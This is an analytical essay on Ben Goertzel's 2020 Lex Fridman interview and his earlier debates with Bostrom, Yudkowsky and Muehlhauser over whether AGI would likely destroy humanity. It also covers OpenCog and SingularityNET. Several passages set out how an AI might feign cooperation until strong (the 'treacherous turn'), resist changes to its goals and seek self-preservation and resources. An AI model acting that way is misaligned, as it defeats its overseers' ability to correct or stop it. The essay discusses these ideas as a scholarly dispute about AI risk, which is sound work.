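# Ben Goertzel on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020): the case for decentralized AGI and against predictions of catastrophe

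## Goertzel's dispute with the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom before 2020

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (June 2020) is a four-hour interview with a researcher who has spent his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across roughly the whole range of tasks that people can. Goertzel argued that AGI is more likely to be good for people if it grows in an open network that nobody owns than if a few companies or governments build it, and that corporate control is a greater danger than a rogue machine. By then he had been arguing for some twenty years with people who think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would probably end humanity.

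Around 2000 Goertzel ran an AI company called Webmind. He later founded the AGI conference series and led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project in which several AI methods share one store of knowledge. The interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011) also lists him as head of Novamente, an AI software company, and chairman of Humanity+, a transhumanist organization. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, a network in which separately owned AI programs find, use and pay one another. Fridman's introduction also mentions the post of chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, the maker of the Sophia robot.

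Goertzel's main opponents worked at the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel recalled that the early Yudkowsky was more excited than frightened, and hoped to build a reliably friendly AGI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind and urged its staff to stop their work or put safety first.

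Fridman introduced Goertzel as a former director of research at the Singularity Institute. In an October 2010 blog post, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also carried, Goertzel explained that he took the title while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, the only research he directed there. The institute and Novamente had together provided the project's seed money in 2008. When the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a discussion of the post on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter noticed that his profile on the institute's website still had him overseeing the whole research division.

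### The argument for catastrophe

Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the argument its most careful form, though Goertzel, in his review, traces nearly all of its main ideas to Yudkowsky. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Because that skill can serve any end, a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. If he is right, we can't assume that a machine will become kind just because it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple mind could not hold a very complex goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns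 logical possibility and leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

Bostrom then argues that such machines would have reason to pursue the same means even if they wanted very different things, because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. An agent has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on survival itself, because it can then keep working toward its goal. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal, because a future self with another goal would no longer work for the present one, though an agent might sometimes change its goals to win the trust of others. Gathering resources is another of these common aims, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already included it among his "basic AI drives" in 2008. Of these aims, it threatens people most directly, because they depend on the same land, energy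 and matter.

The next difficulty is telling a machine what people want. Yudkowsky holds that human values are complex and fragile, so a short description of them makes sense only to someone who already shares the values it leaves out. Goertzel quotes Bostrom's illustrations, in which a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

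A hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself very quickly from human level to superintelligence, would leave no time to correct a slight error in its goal. In Bostrom's fastest version, this takes minutes, hours or days. Good behaviour beforehand would prove little, because a weak AI has reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to do without human approval. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the treacherous turn. On this account, the AI would defend the wrong goal and take what it needs to pursue it before anyone could step in.

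### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 commenters on Goertzel's blog told him that creating AGI without a proof of its friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. In reply, Goertzel called this belief the Scary Idea, the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without proven safety will very probably end the human race. He said he had found no clear argument for it, so in the IEET post he assembled one from conversations and his reading, then answered its four premises in turn.

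1. *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.* Goertzel found this reasonably plausible without being convinced. Great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages crushing other beings, he thought, but he was no surer of that than of its opposite.
2. *Human values are so fragile that an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose respect for them.* Goertzel thought human values fairly robust. They have changed throughout history, they already take many forms, and he expected them to go on changing alongside AGI.
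3. *Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could hardly stop one.* He thought a hard takeoff possible, at odds he could not estimate. He considered it very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected the approach to that level to be somewhat gradual.
4. *A hard takeoff from any design without proven friendliness would probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.* Goertzel had no strong sense of these odds either. They would depend, he suspected, on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

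Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts the premises. He also agreed with Bostrom that AGI is an existential risk and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. But he denied that anyone had shown this to be the likely outcome. He worried much more about "nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs and using them for massive destruction".

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof of safety that his critics wanted. A proof about a physical computer assumes that current physics is correct, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of friendliness into a goal exact enough for a theorem. GOLEM, his own design for an AGI that might provably keep its original goal, would need far too much computing power to be practical. He proposed instead that researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot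 butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and use what they learned to work toward a theory. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He argued that waiting would also do harm, since people were dying of diseases that AGI might cure.

This plan depends heavily on his answer to the third premise. If an early system could take off without warning, the experiment itself could cause the disaster, and Goertzel acknowledged that believers in the Scary Idea would object for this reason.

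### Replies on LessWrong and from Luke Muehlhauser

Some LessWrong readers at least partly sided with Goertzel. Several agreed that the institute should have one well-organized statement of its case, and other commenters mostly replied with links. One reader feared that too much rigour would let a less careful team finish first.

One of the better objections drew on ordinary programming. Untested parts of a program usually contain bugs, and in a self-improving AGI one of those parts is whatever keeps it from killing people. Running the program to test that part might set off the takeoff. Other commenters suggested that builders could raise the system's abilities in controlled steps, or that the machine could repair itself. But one reply pointed out that a machine with a bug in its goals would not want to fix it, because nothing would be wrong when judged by those goals.

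Another exchange concerned whether a superintelligence might find it worthwhile to keep people around as trading partners, since even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. Two commenters pointed out that this principle, comparative advantage, assumes the stronger party cannot take the weaker one apart and use the material to make a more productive partner.

Goertzel debated Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, more fully in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which returned to the random-mind argument. Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer and Muehlhauser's co-author, said that superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. She argued that a random mind would not be friendly.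 Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He envisioned a system with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, which people would raise with care and bring into society. By his account, Salamon then retreated to the much weaker claim that the risk was not zero.

Muehlhauser conceded in March 2012 that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He did not give up the view.

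Goertzel told Muehlhauser that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, and that a superintelligence was very unlikely to have it. Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean beyond Goertzel not sharing the goal, and why a machine that had the goal would ever give it up. Goertzel replied that computing with explicit goals takes a lot of resources, so a real system would run partly on other processes, which might lead it away from some goals and toward others. He thought a mind that could revise its goals from experience would be very unlikely to settle on that one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the institute had none for its side either.

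In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), Goertzel countered the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's paper with an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world, a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which final goals it is likely to have. Bostrom had given the example of a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi. Goertzel predicted that such a machine would lose such an idiotic goal. One commenter objected that people with no inborn interest in pi have happily devoted their working lives to it.

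Muehlhauser then dropped the word "intelligence" and spoke only of a machine's power to reshape the world to its preferences. He argued that people have complicated desires and are confused about them, so a very powerful machine would almost certainly optimize for something else. A machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, would do so by whatever means necessary.

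A commenter on the first part of the dialogue had already expressed the same worry more sharply. The commenter argued that an AI would become enormously powerful during a hard takeoff, and its goals would become fixed. Unless those goals included everything that matters to people, the result would be horrible, and they would not include it all by accident. This argument does not depend on random minds, so it applies equally to an AGI that kind people have raised with nearly the right goals. The commenter saw only two ways to avoid the bad result. Goals that start close to human values might move the rest of the way before becoming fixed, or the range of acceptable goals might be wide enough that the AI's goals need only fall somewhere within it. The commenter thought either belief would be an article of faith.

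Goertzel did not fully answer this in the dialogue. He doubted that "optimizing" would be a useful description of a superhuman mind, and compared the idea to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power". If he is right, the goals never become fixed. But a mind that can drift away from Mickey Mouse can also drift away from kindness, and he offered only intuition for thinking that the drift would favour people. One commenter tried to support him with the example of the human brain, which evolved for survival and mating and now also produces hermits and composers. Another replied that this had happened only once.

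In his closing remarks to Muehlhauser, Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that a properly raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but could fully defend by argument only the claim that it might. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition," he said. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while banning someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria.

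### The 2015 review of Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) carried the argument to a much larger public. Goertzel credited it with helping to persuade Elon Musk to give $10 million for research on making AI beneficial, the two largest shares of which went to Bostrom's institute and to MIRI. His review boils the position that Bostrom and Yudkowsky share down to six claims:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible.
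2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. People will find the course of such a machine very hard to predict.
4. A human-level AGI with friendly goals, if free to modify itself, will probably stop pursuing them.
5. It will most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values.
6. Quite likely this would be the end of the human race.

Goertzel tended to agree with the first four claims, partly agreed with the fifth, and agreed "not so much" with the sixth. He noted that this put him far closer to Bostrom than to most people. His agreement with the fourth claim is awkward for both men. Bostrom had argued in 2012 that a capable agent protects its final goals. Goertzel expected AGI to outgrow the goals its makers give it, which makes Bostrom's example of a machine devoted to making paperclips less likely, but also makes it harder to count on an AGI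 staying benevolent.

His chief complaint was that Bostrom shows catastrophe to be possible and then writes as if he had shown it to be likely. Goertzel noted that thermodynamics allows, in principle, for a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about it. He also objected that when Bostrom writes that a "wide range" of goals would lead agents to the same means, he could mean 90 per cent of goals or 0.01 per cent. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thought it showed only that doom is plausible. In 2010 he had counted Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. He now treated the book as a more rigorous version of that idea, though he granted that Bostrom never explicitly claims in it that ordinary AGI research would probably kill everyone.

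The complaint is a good objection to anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis alone as a forecast, but it does not show that the danger is small. Goertzel wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had no rational basis for estimating the odds, but also that he thought the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high". He presented this as his own subjective estimate, so it is open to the same objection.

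Goertzel also questioned whether superintelligences would care about preserving themselves. An AGI free to build any successor it can imagine has more options than one that insists on a successor continuous with itself, so he expected the first kind to win if AGIs competed. He saw no reason to assume the resulting world would be hostile to people. There is also no obvious reason to assume it would be friendly if the winners are whichever systems build the most powerful successors.

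The review's political argument is about who should be allowed to do the research. Bostrom had written that an international project to develop safe superintelligence would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise", perhaps with its scientists physically isolated from the rest of the world. Even if all of humanity sponsored the project, it might employ only one scientist. Goertzel called this outlook "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small and exceptionally rational group can safely do the work. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few. Goertzel also doubted that governments could enforce such a restriction, since they struggle to control even nuclear weapons, which require special materials and expensive machinery. He argued that AGI needs less and has obvious commercial uses,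 and that Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were already driving progress in AI.

He preferred open-source development, as in OpenCog, but acknowledged its main risk, that a terrorist group or a dictator could copy the code and build something terrible with it. He expected such people to move more slowly than the worldwide community of developers. He also thought open development would make it more likely that several AGIs emerge in different places and have to coordinate with one another. Whether that prevents disasters better than a single project would was "open to debate, though my guess is that it does". His defense of the AGI Nanny in the same review complicates his case against central control, since he concedes that it would be a kind of police state. He trusted that compassionate ethics and material abundance would make it unlike the police states of the past.

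The dispute reflected different views of what intelligence is. In Goertzel's account, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think of an intelligent system as something that maximizes a reward. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, had instead proposed "open-ended intelligence", a process in which many different interacting agents reach higher and higher levels of coordination with no goal given in advance. Their examples include evolution, the growth of brains, beehives and human societies. On this view, goals roughly describe what a system is doing for a while. A growing child comes to care about new things, and Goertzel argued that an AGI locked into its first goals could never develop in that way. He had designed OpenCog around explicit goals, but even there the goals would only guide the system.

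Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other", which flatly contradicts orthogonality. If so, nobody should try to build an AGI guaranteed to keep its original goals forever. Goertzel thought people should ask how they can take part in the growth of the next kinds of intelligence and still feel they belong to the result. He called natural selection, his main example of open-ended growth, "extremely cruel and wasteful", and hoped AGI could be just as open-ended without the cruelty. He saw the most promise in building AGIs that are cooperative by nature, since a system open to feedback seemed to him less likely to twist what people had asked of it. He offered this as an intuition and wrote that there were no guarantees.

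## What Goertzel argued in June 2020: why an open network would be safer

Fridman released *Ben Goertzel*, an episode of four hours and nine minutes, on June 22, 2020. The outline on Fridman's website has 21 parts, on subjects from Dostoevsky to colonizing Mars, and none of them is about AI safety. Goertzel discussed AI safety while talking about the Sophia robot, SingularityNET, the coronavirus pandemic and the meaning of life. He made several arguments for building AGI in the open and said a few sentences about catastrophe.

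### What he said about catastrophe

While explaining why he had worked on Sophia, Goertzel turned at 2:56:55 to the fear that AGI would harm people. "Emotionally, I'm not driven to that sort of paranoia," he said, but intellectually he had to "assign a non-zero probability" to a bad outcome. He reasoned that nobody can predict a machine ten times as smart as its makers, just as his dog can't predict what he will do tomorrow.

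Goertzel gave no figure for the risk, and his words would fit an estimate of one in a million or one in two. He offered his remark about paranoia as a description of his own temperament, not as evidence that the risk is small.

He returned to the subject near the end, between 4:04 and 4:06, saying that people might "annihilate all life on the planet" or reach forms of experience that nobody can now imagine. "We may well be at a bifurcation point now," he said, meaning that what people do today could greatly affect which of these happens. He complained of people who think only about their own narrow aims, admitted to having some himself, and said he was putting as much energy as he could into the better outcome. He thought Elon Musk understood the situation far better than almost anyone else in a comparable position, but called him "much more paranoid than I am".

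In these passages Goertzel did not name Bostrom or Yudkowsky or go through their arguments. Fridman's introduction mentions MIRI as a place where Goertzel used to work. Goertzel did allude to the kind of disaster Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, for example at 3:40:07, when he spoke of an AGI that "just considers us an inefficient use of molecules". But the episode does not explain why anyone expects such a machine, or why Goertzel doubts it. He addressed those points in the essays and dialogues of 2010 to 2015.

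### Decent people in harmful companies

Goertzel argued against corporate control from about 3:29 to 3:34. He said that half a dozen companies were hiring most people with AI doctorates and using their work "for their own proprietary good". He described corporations as "intelligences in themselves", with shareholder value as their "sole objective function", AI researchers' term for the quantity a system is designed to maximize. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault, a single goal that leaves out most of what people care about, and Goertzel thought corporations were already machines of roughly this kind.

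His example was the genetic testing company 23andMe, which had exclusively licensed its customers' DNA data to the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline. The scientific value lies in the pooled collection. Anyone who wanted to invite the same customers to put their DNA data into an open repository would need the customer list, which also belonged to 23andMe.

At 3:30:49 he called this "a greater risk to humanity from AI than rogue AGIs" remaking the universe. He said the people involved are mostly good-hearted, and that he knew many people at Google and found them very nice. But even Mark Zuckerberg or Larry Page, he said, has employees to pay and a legal duty to shareholders. Goertzel had seen something similar while working with US Army Intelligence during the Iraq war. The people he met there were kind to his children and his dogs, but one defended waterboarding prisoners "a bit" because the enemy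 would do much worse. He thought most people want to do good and are very good at convincing themselves that whatever they are doing is good.

Goertzel had made this complaint more sharply earlier, at about 3:07. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had criticized Hanson Robotics for letting the public believe that Sophia was far more intelligent than it was. Goertzel found the criticism ironic because, in his view, LeCun's company used machine learning to steer people "toward vapid consumerism".

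This plausibly explains how an organization can do harm without anyone in it wishing to, but it doesn't establish how likely a rogue AGI is. Goertzel ranked the two dangers without estimating the size of either, so both could be large. Extinction is also irreversible, unlike the closing of a DNA database, which a legislature can undo.

The two dangers may be connected. If shareholders push a company to put profit first, they also push it to release a powerful system before anyone understands it. Someone who accepts Goertzel's view of corporations therefore has a reason to worry more about rogue AGI, at least while corporations are building it.

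### Small elites, democracy and Linux

Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that a small, tightly controlled project might build the first superintelligence. In the interview, starting at 3:34:40, Goertzel gave a general reason to distrust such groups. He began with the line, usually credited to Winston Churchill, that democracy is the worst system of government apart from all the others. He then said that "a small elite group that knows what's best" has to bring in more people, who disagree and start to play politics, and some of whom take bribes. Even if the founders did know best, the resulting organization may not. He claimed only "a more mixed track record" for democratic governments.

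His example of the alternative was Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. He said that some of the people in charge of it had faults, and that not all of them had tried to reform. But he thought Linux had still done a lot of good, especially in poor countries, where people who can't afford commercial software run it on their devices. He concluded at 3:37:14 that open and democratic methods "can be ethically better than the sum of the parts". He made a similar point about universities, which he considered a horrible way to organize research but still better than the others. He thought a company can do better, but only for a short time.

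Linux supports part of this argument. Its code is open and anyone may copy and change it, which limits what its leaders can get away with. But Linus Torvalds, who started the project, has the last word on what goes into the official kernel, and a hierarchy of maintainers filters the changes that reach him. Democracies likewise spread power while keeping courts and police. Both combine wide participation with people who have the authority to say no, and a network with no controller would have no one with that authority.

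Goertzel had touched on this difficulty earlier, at about 39:00, when he recalled arguing with his great-grandparents, who believed that the state would one day wither away. As a cynical teenager, he thought people would cheat each other without "some structure" to stop them. He had since become more hopeful about what people are capable of, but said at 41:12 that how to get there is "a quite different question".

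When Linux developers release a serious bug, someone finds it and they publish a fix. This works because the computers and their owners are still there afterwards. People who fear a hard takeoff think the first serious mistake with AGI could leave no one able to fix it.

### Values learned on the job

At about 3:37:45, Goertzel said he expected AGI to grow out of AI that already does practical work, such as driving cars, diagnosing diseases and controlling humanoid robots, but also "operating killer drones" and spying on people for governments. In his view, an early AGI's character would depend partly on which of these uses it developed from. If it emerged from many programs working together, much would also depend on who set the terms of their cooperation.

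Goertzel hoped to see OpenCog systems used in medicine, homes and offices and connected through SingularityNET, with people governing the network "in a democratic and decentralized way". He thought anyone who achieved something like this, with or without his technology, would improve the odds of a good outcome.

About forty minutes earlier, from 2:57:22 to 2:58:50, Goertzel had explained how the work would instil good values. He said that, given how little anyone knows, the best way to make an AGI benevolent is to give it love and compassion "the way that we do our own children". In his view, children learn kindness largely by doing kind things beside their parents, which gives them an intuitive sense of it that no list of rules could. Robots could learn it the same way by working as teaching assistants and nurses. This idea was part of what drew him to Sophia and its creator, David Hanson,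 who wanted to build machines that could look people in the eye and care about them. Goertzel contrasted this approach with the more abstract one of specifying "the complex patterns of human values, blah, blah, blah".

Goertzel set many of his AGI ambitions aside for a time while working on the actual robot. "The first principle is the robot is always broken," he said. The team started with a simple version of every part so that the whole system did something, and planned to improve the parts one by one. The result mixed hand-written rules with neural networks. Audiences also expected Sophia to chat about sports and the weather, which it had never experienced. Goertzel said that if AGI had been the aim, he would have built a robot that simply learned about what was in front of it. Sophia did not test whether an AI can learn compassion by caring for people, because it did not learn in the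 way that idea requires.

Goertzel's own account of human nature in the same interview weakens the comparison with children. From about 32:00 he explained that evolution gave people both selfish and altruistic drives. Selection among individuals favours spreading one's own genes, while selection among groups favours helping the tribe. A child who learns to share is building on an inborn drive, but a machine has no such ancestry, and at 36:10 Goertzel himself left open whether all possible AGIs would have the human mixture of drives. A robot nurse could learn what comforts a patient without coming to care about the patient's comfort.

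At 3:48:25 Goertzel said confidently that it should be possible to build an AGI that needs nothing like pain, and that it would be "fundamentally healthier and more benevolent than human beings". He may be right, since a good deal of human cruelty comes from people who are hurt or afraid. But knowing what it is like to hurt is also the source of much sympathy, and he did not say what would take its place in an AGI.

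Openness also creates a practical problem. If an AGI's values depend on the jobs it does first, someone has to make sure it gets the right jobs, and in an open network nobody can reserve a program for nurses. Openness gives more people the chance to train an AGI well, but an army or a secret police force can also download the same code, or hire the same programs, and train them on its own work.

### Spreading before the regulators arrive

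Between about 2:47 and 2:49:33, Goertzel argued for speed. He distinguished the SingularityNET protocol, which anyone can use and nobody controls, from the official marketplace his organization runs on it. If he listed an Iranian AI genius's work on the marketplace, he said, Donald Trump could send "jackbooted thugs" to arrest him for doing business with Iran. But neither Goertzel nor the US government could stop someone else from opening an Iranian marketplace on the same protocol. He saw such workarounds as "a defense mechanism" in case regulation went in the wrong direction.

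His precedent was music sharing. Napster and BitTorrent let people copy songs from each other's computers, and they spread before the industry or the law could respond. Some people are now "baffled by the idea of paying for music". He wanted to release AI and large datasets the same way, so that they would be "the reality the regulators have to deal with". At 3:27 he made the same point about a SingularityNET spin-off for sharing medical data. He said such tools can start out unregulated, and if they catch on before regulators step in, they have already changed how the world works. He admitted that he was promoting his own projects.

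At about 2:41 he also questioned whether governments could distinguish AI from ordinary software. A government that wanted to control all adaptive programs might have to control all software, which he thought possible but plainly did not want.

The history of file sharing offers some support for the technical side of his argument. Napster kept a central index of who had which songs, so American courts could shut it down in 2001 by acting against one company. BitTorrent has no central index and is still in use. But most listeners later moved to subscription services owned by a few large companies, so starting early with a decentralized tool does not guarantee that control will stay decentralized.

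This argument fits less well than the others with the rest of Goertzel's position. If a bad government cannot shut down a network, a good one cannot either, even after a program on it turns out to be dangerous. Free copying of songs cost record companies money, but they could survive the loss. Goertzel's 2010 plan had left humanity free to pause after studying early AGIs, but that freedom means very little if the code is already running on thousands of separately owned machines and no one can withdraw it.

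### Bostrom on the costs of openness

The main published case on the other side is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom separately considers the short- and long-run effects of sharing source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He does not argue that secrecy is better in general.

He concedes that openness has many benefits. He expects it to do mostly good in the near term, since knowledge costs almost nothing to copy and more people can use it if it is free. Openness would probably speed up AI development, which matters to people alive now, who would otherwise die before they could enjoy the benefits. It also makes it harder for a small group to keep the gains of AI for itself, a concern close to Goertzel's own worry about corporations. Outsiders who care about safety could study the most advanced systems and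 help find their faults. He thinks sharing safety techniques and being open about goals are good on almost any view.

His objection concerns the period just before someone builds very advanced AI. The safest way to finish the job might take an extra six months or make the system somewhat less capable. A developer with a year's lead can accept that and stay ahead. If everyone shares code and results, nobody has that lead, and anyone who takes the extra six months gets overtaken. Openness could then produce a race that only developers who skip the safety work can win. This would hold even if every developer meant well, much as corporations, in Goertzel's account, do harm even though the people in them are decent.

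Goertzel did not address this difficulty in the interview. He might answer that companies already race one another whether or not they publish, and that no single developer can be trusted to use a lead for safety. Those are fair points against relying on secrecy, but publishing would still let more competitors catch up with a developer who wanted to slow down. How much this matters depends on how much time safety takes. Goertzel probably thought it took rather little, since he hoped to instil values in the course of ordinary work.

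### How risk adds up across many developers

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates why the number of developers matters. Suppose that a single company working alone has a 20 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous AGI, while each developer in an open network has only a 1 per cent chance, independent of the others. With n developers in the network, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

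| Independent developers, each with a 1% risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 22 | 19.8% |
| 23 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 63% |

The open network becomes more dangerous than the company once it has 23 developers, even though each developer's risk is one-twentieth of the company's. To keep the joint risk of 100 developers at 20 per cent, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.22 per cent.

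The comparison makes central control look safer than the arrangement Goertzel was arguing against, which involved several companies and governments. If five companies each run an independent 20 per cent risk, their combined risk is 67 per cent, slightly higher than that of the hundred careful developers. Concentration keeps the number of chances for something to go wrong low only if one project remains, or if the few that remain agree on limits.

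Goertzel's best reply is that the developers in a network are not independent, because they use each other's programs, see each other's results and can warn each other about faults. When one releases something dangerous, the rest may be able to contain it, and having many AGIs of similar strength may keep any one of them from taking over. In the example with 100 developers, the others would have to stop about 78 per cent of the would-be disasters to bring the joint risk down to 20 per cent. If they could stop nearly all the disasters, the network would be much safer than the lone company.

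This reply works only if the other systems are strong enough, willing to act and free of the same fault. Programs that share code can share its flaws, so a system meant to restrain another may fail at the same moment. The other systems would also need time to respond. They would have months or years if AI approached human level gradually, as Goertzel expected, but only hours in the fastest takeoff that Bostrom describes.

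## OpenCog, SingularityNET and the forecasts, from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Goertzel hoped to build such a network by connecting OpenCog systems, and simpler programs belonging to other people, through SingularityNET.

Goertzel said on the podcast that the main difference between OpenCog and SingularityNET is how closely their parts connect. Programs inside OpenCog work in the same computer memory, while those on SingularityNET run on different machines and exchange only requests and answers. He compared this to the body, where cells within a brain region are densely connected, but the brain is much more loosely connected to the hormone system.

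### One shared graph

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a graph of points, called nodes, and the links between them. Unlike a link in an ordinary graph, which joins two nodes, an Atomspace link can join three or more, or point to another link or a whole section of the graph. This lets the system record, for instance, that it rejects an entire body of information. Nodes and links also carry numbers that represent things such as how likely a statement is to be true or how important it is for some purpose.

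Several kinds of program read from this graph and write back to it. Some do logic, some look for recurring patterns, some evolve procedures by trial and selection, and neural networks supply information from images and sound. These programs add and delete nodes as they work, whereas most neural networks keep a fixed structure and change only the numbers inside it.

The basic step in OpenCog's logic joins two links to make a third. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Suppose the graph records that 90 per cent of patients with a certain gene have a high level of some protein, and that 80 per cent of people with that high level respond to a drug. If the gene makes no other difference to the response, at least 72 per cent of patients with the gene should respond (0.9 × 0.8). The logic program can then add a direct link from the gene to the response.

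The same two nodes can also have a second kind of link, for attention, which records how much attention to one should increase attention to the other. A strong attention link can prompt the logic program to look for a logical relation between the nodes, and a logical relation can redirect attention. In *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel said he most wanted the programs to help each other when they got stuck. A logic program often faces too many possible next steps, and a neural network working on the same graph might pick out the promising ones. This requires every program to store its unfinished reasoning in the same form, which Goertzel said his team had worked out how to do.

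Goertzel admitted that decades of this work had "not yet been cashed out in an AGI system". His consulting business had used OpenCog for narrower jobs. Cisco had trained a separate neural network for each of several street cameras, because what one network learned did not carry over to another camera. Goertzel's team fed the output of all the networks into one graph and searched it for patterns. He said this worked well, but that connecting the networks to the graph was clumsy. OpenCog ran on dozens of machines, and he wanted it to run on 10,000. By June 2020 he and Alexey Potapov's team in St. Petersburg had begun to rewrite it from scratch.

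### How a request travels through SingularityNET

SingularityNET was partly inspired by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought of a mind as a society of many small programs. Goertzel thought a human-like mind needs somewhat more central control than that. He had a similar disagreement with Francis Heylighen when they organized a conference in Brussels in 2001 on a global network of AIs. Heylighen wanted the individual AIs to be simple, with all the intelligence in the collective. Goertzel thought it more practical for some members, such as OpenCog systems, to be fairly intelligent on their own. His version leaves more power with the owners of individual programs, because if a few programs provide most of the intelligence, their owners can have great influence over the network even though nobody owns it.

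Each AI on SingularityNET runs on whatever machine its owner chooses, inside a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. A small helper program in the same container interacts with the rest of the network. The blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, holds the AI's identity, the services it offers and its ratings from other programs, but not the AI itself.

Suppose a hospital's program needs help analysing some gene data. It sends a query through the network, and a discovery mechanism running between the members' own machines finds programs that offer the service. The hospital's program checks their ratings and contacts one of them, and the two negotiate the job and the price. If they agree, the hospital's program pays, sends the data and receives the analysis. It then records a rating of the other program on the blockchain, where later customers can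 see it. The blockchain stops anyone from quietly altering the rating, but it does not check whether the analysis was right. A dishonest owner could also set up several programs to give one another high ratings.

Goertzel said at 2:36:59 that "only 50 to 100 AIs" were running on SingularityNET, and he listed several obstacles. He wanted to run the AIs on the blockchain itself, but the blockchains available when he started were too slow, and he thought newer ones could do it only in some cases. Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Amazon had far more money, and their centralized systems were in some ways simpler to build. OpenCog took a lot of mental effort to learn. He said putting an AI on SingularityNET was much easier, although "the blockchain is still kind of a pain".

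### GPT-3, DeepMind and the record since

A small project could hope to beat those companies only if their approach was wrong, and Goertzel largely thought it was. He conceded that neural networks had worked "much better than I thought they would", but said that current designs on their own "will never get you anywhere near AGI".

Fridman asked Goertzel whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, understood language. "No, no, it understands nothing," Goertzel replied, calling it a complete but brilliant idiot. He expected the same of a hypothetical GPT-20. When Fridman asked whether making the model larger would still not lead to understanding, Goertzel answered that a faster car won't get you to Mars either.

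He based this partly on his own research. His team wanted a program to learn a language's grammar from unlabelled text. They first looked for rules of grammar inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3, and found only a tangle. So they had a separate, symbolic program propose a rule and write some sentences that followed it and others that broke it. If the transformer rated the sentences that followed the rule as more probable, the rule was likely to be correct. Goertzel concluded that transformers learn many shallow patterns but form no abstract representation of the text.

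The experiment showed that the transformer's internal state was untidy, but this is weak evidence for Goertzel's belief that transformers do not turn what they learn into abstract ideas. He said that when researchers had sentences with the grammar already marked, they could train a simple mapping to read a sentence's structure from that internal state, so the information was there, even if it was scattered. He also suspected that the brain's visual cortex stores what it learns in a similar tangle, and that other parts of the cortex turn it into abstract ideas.

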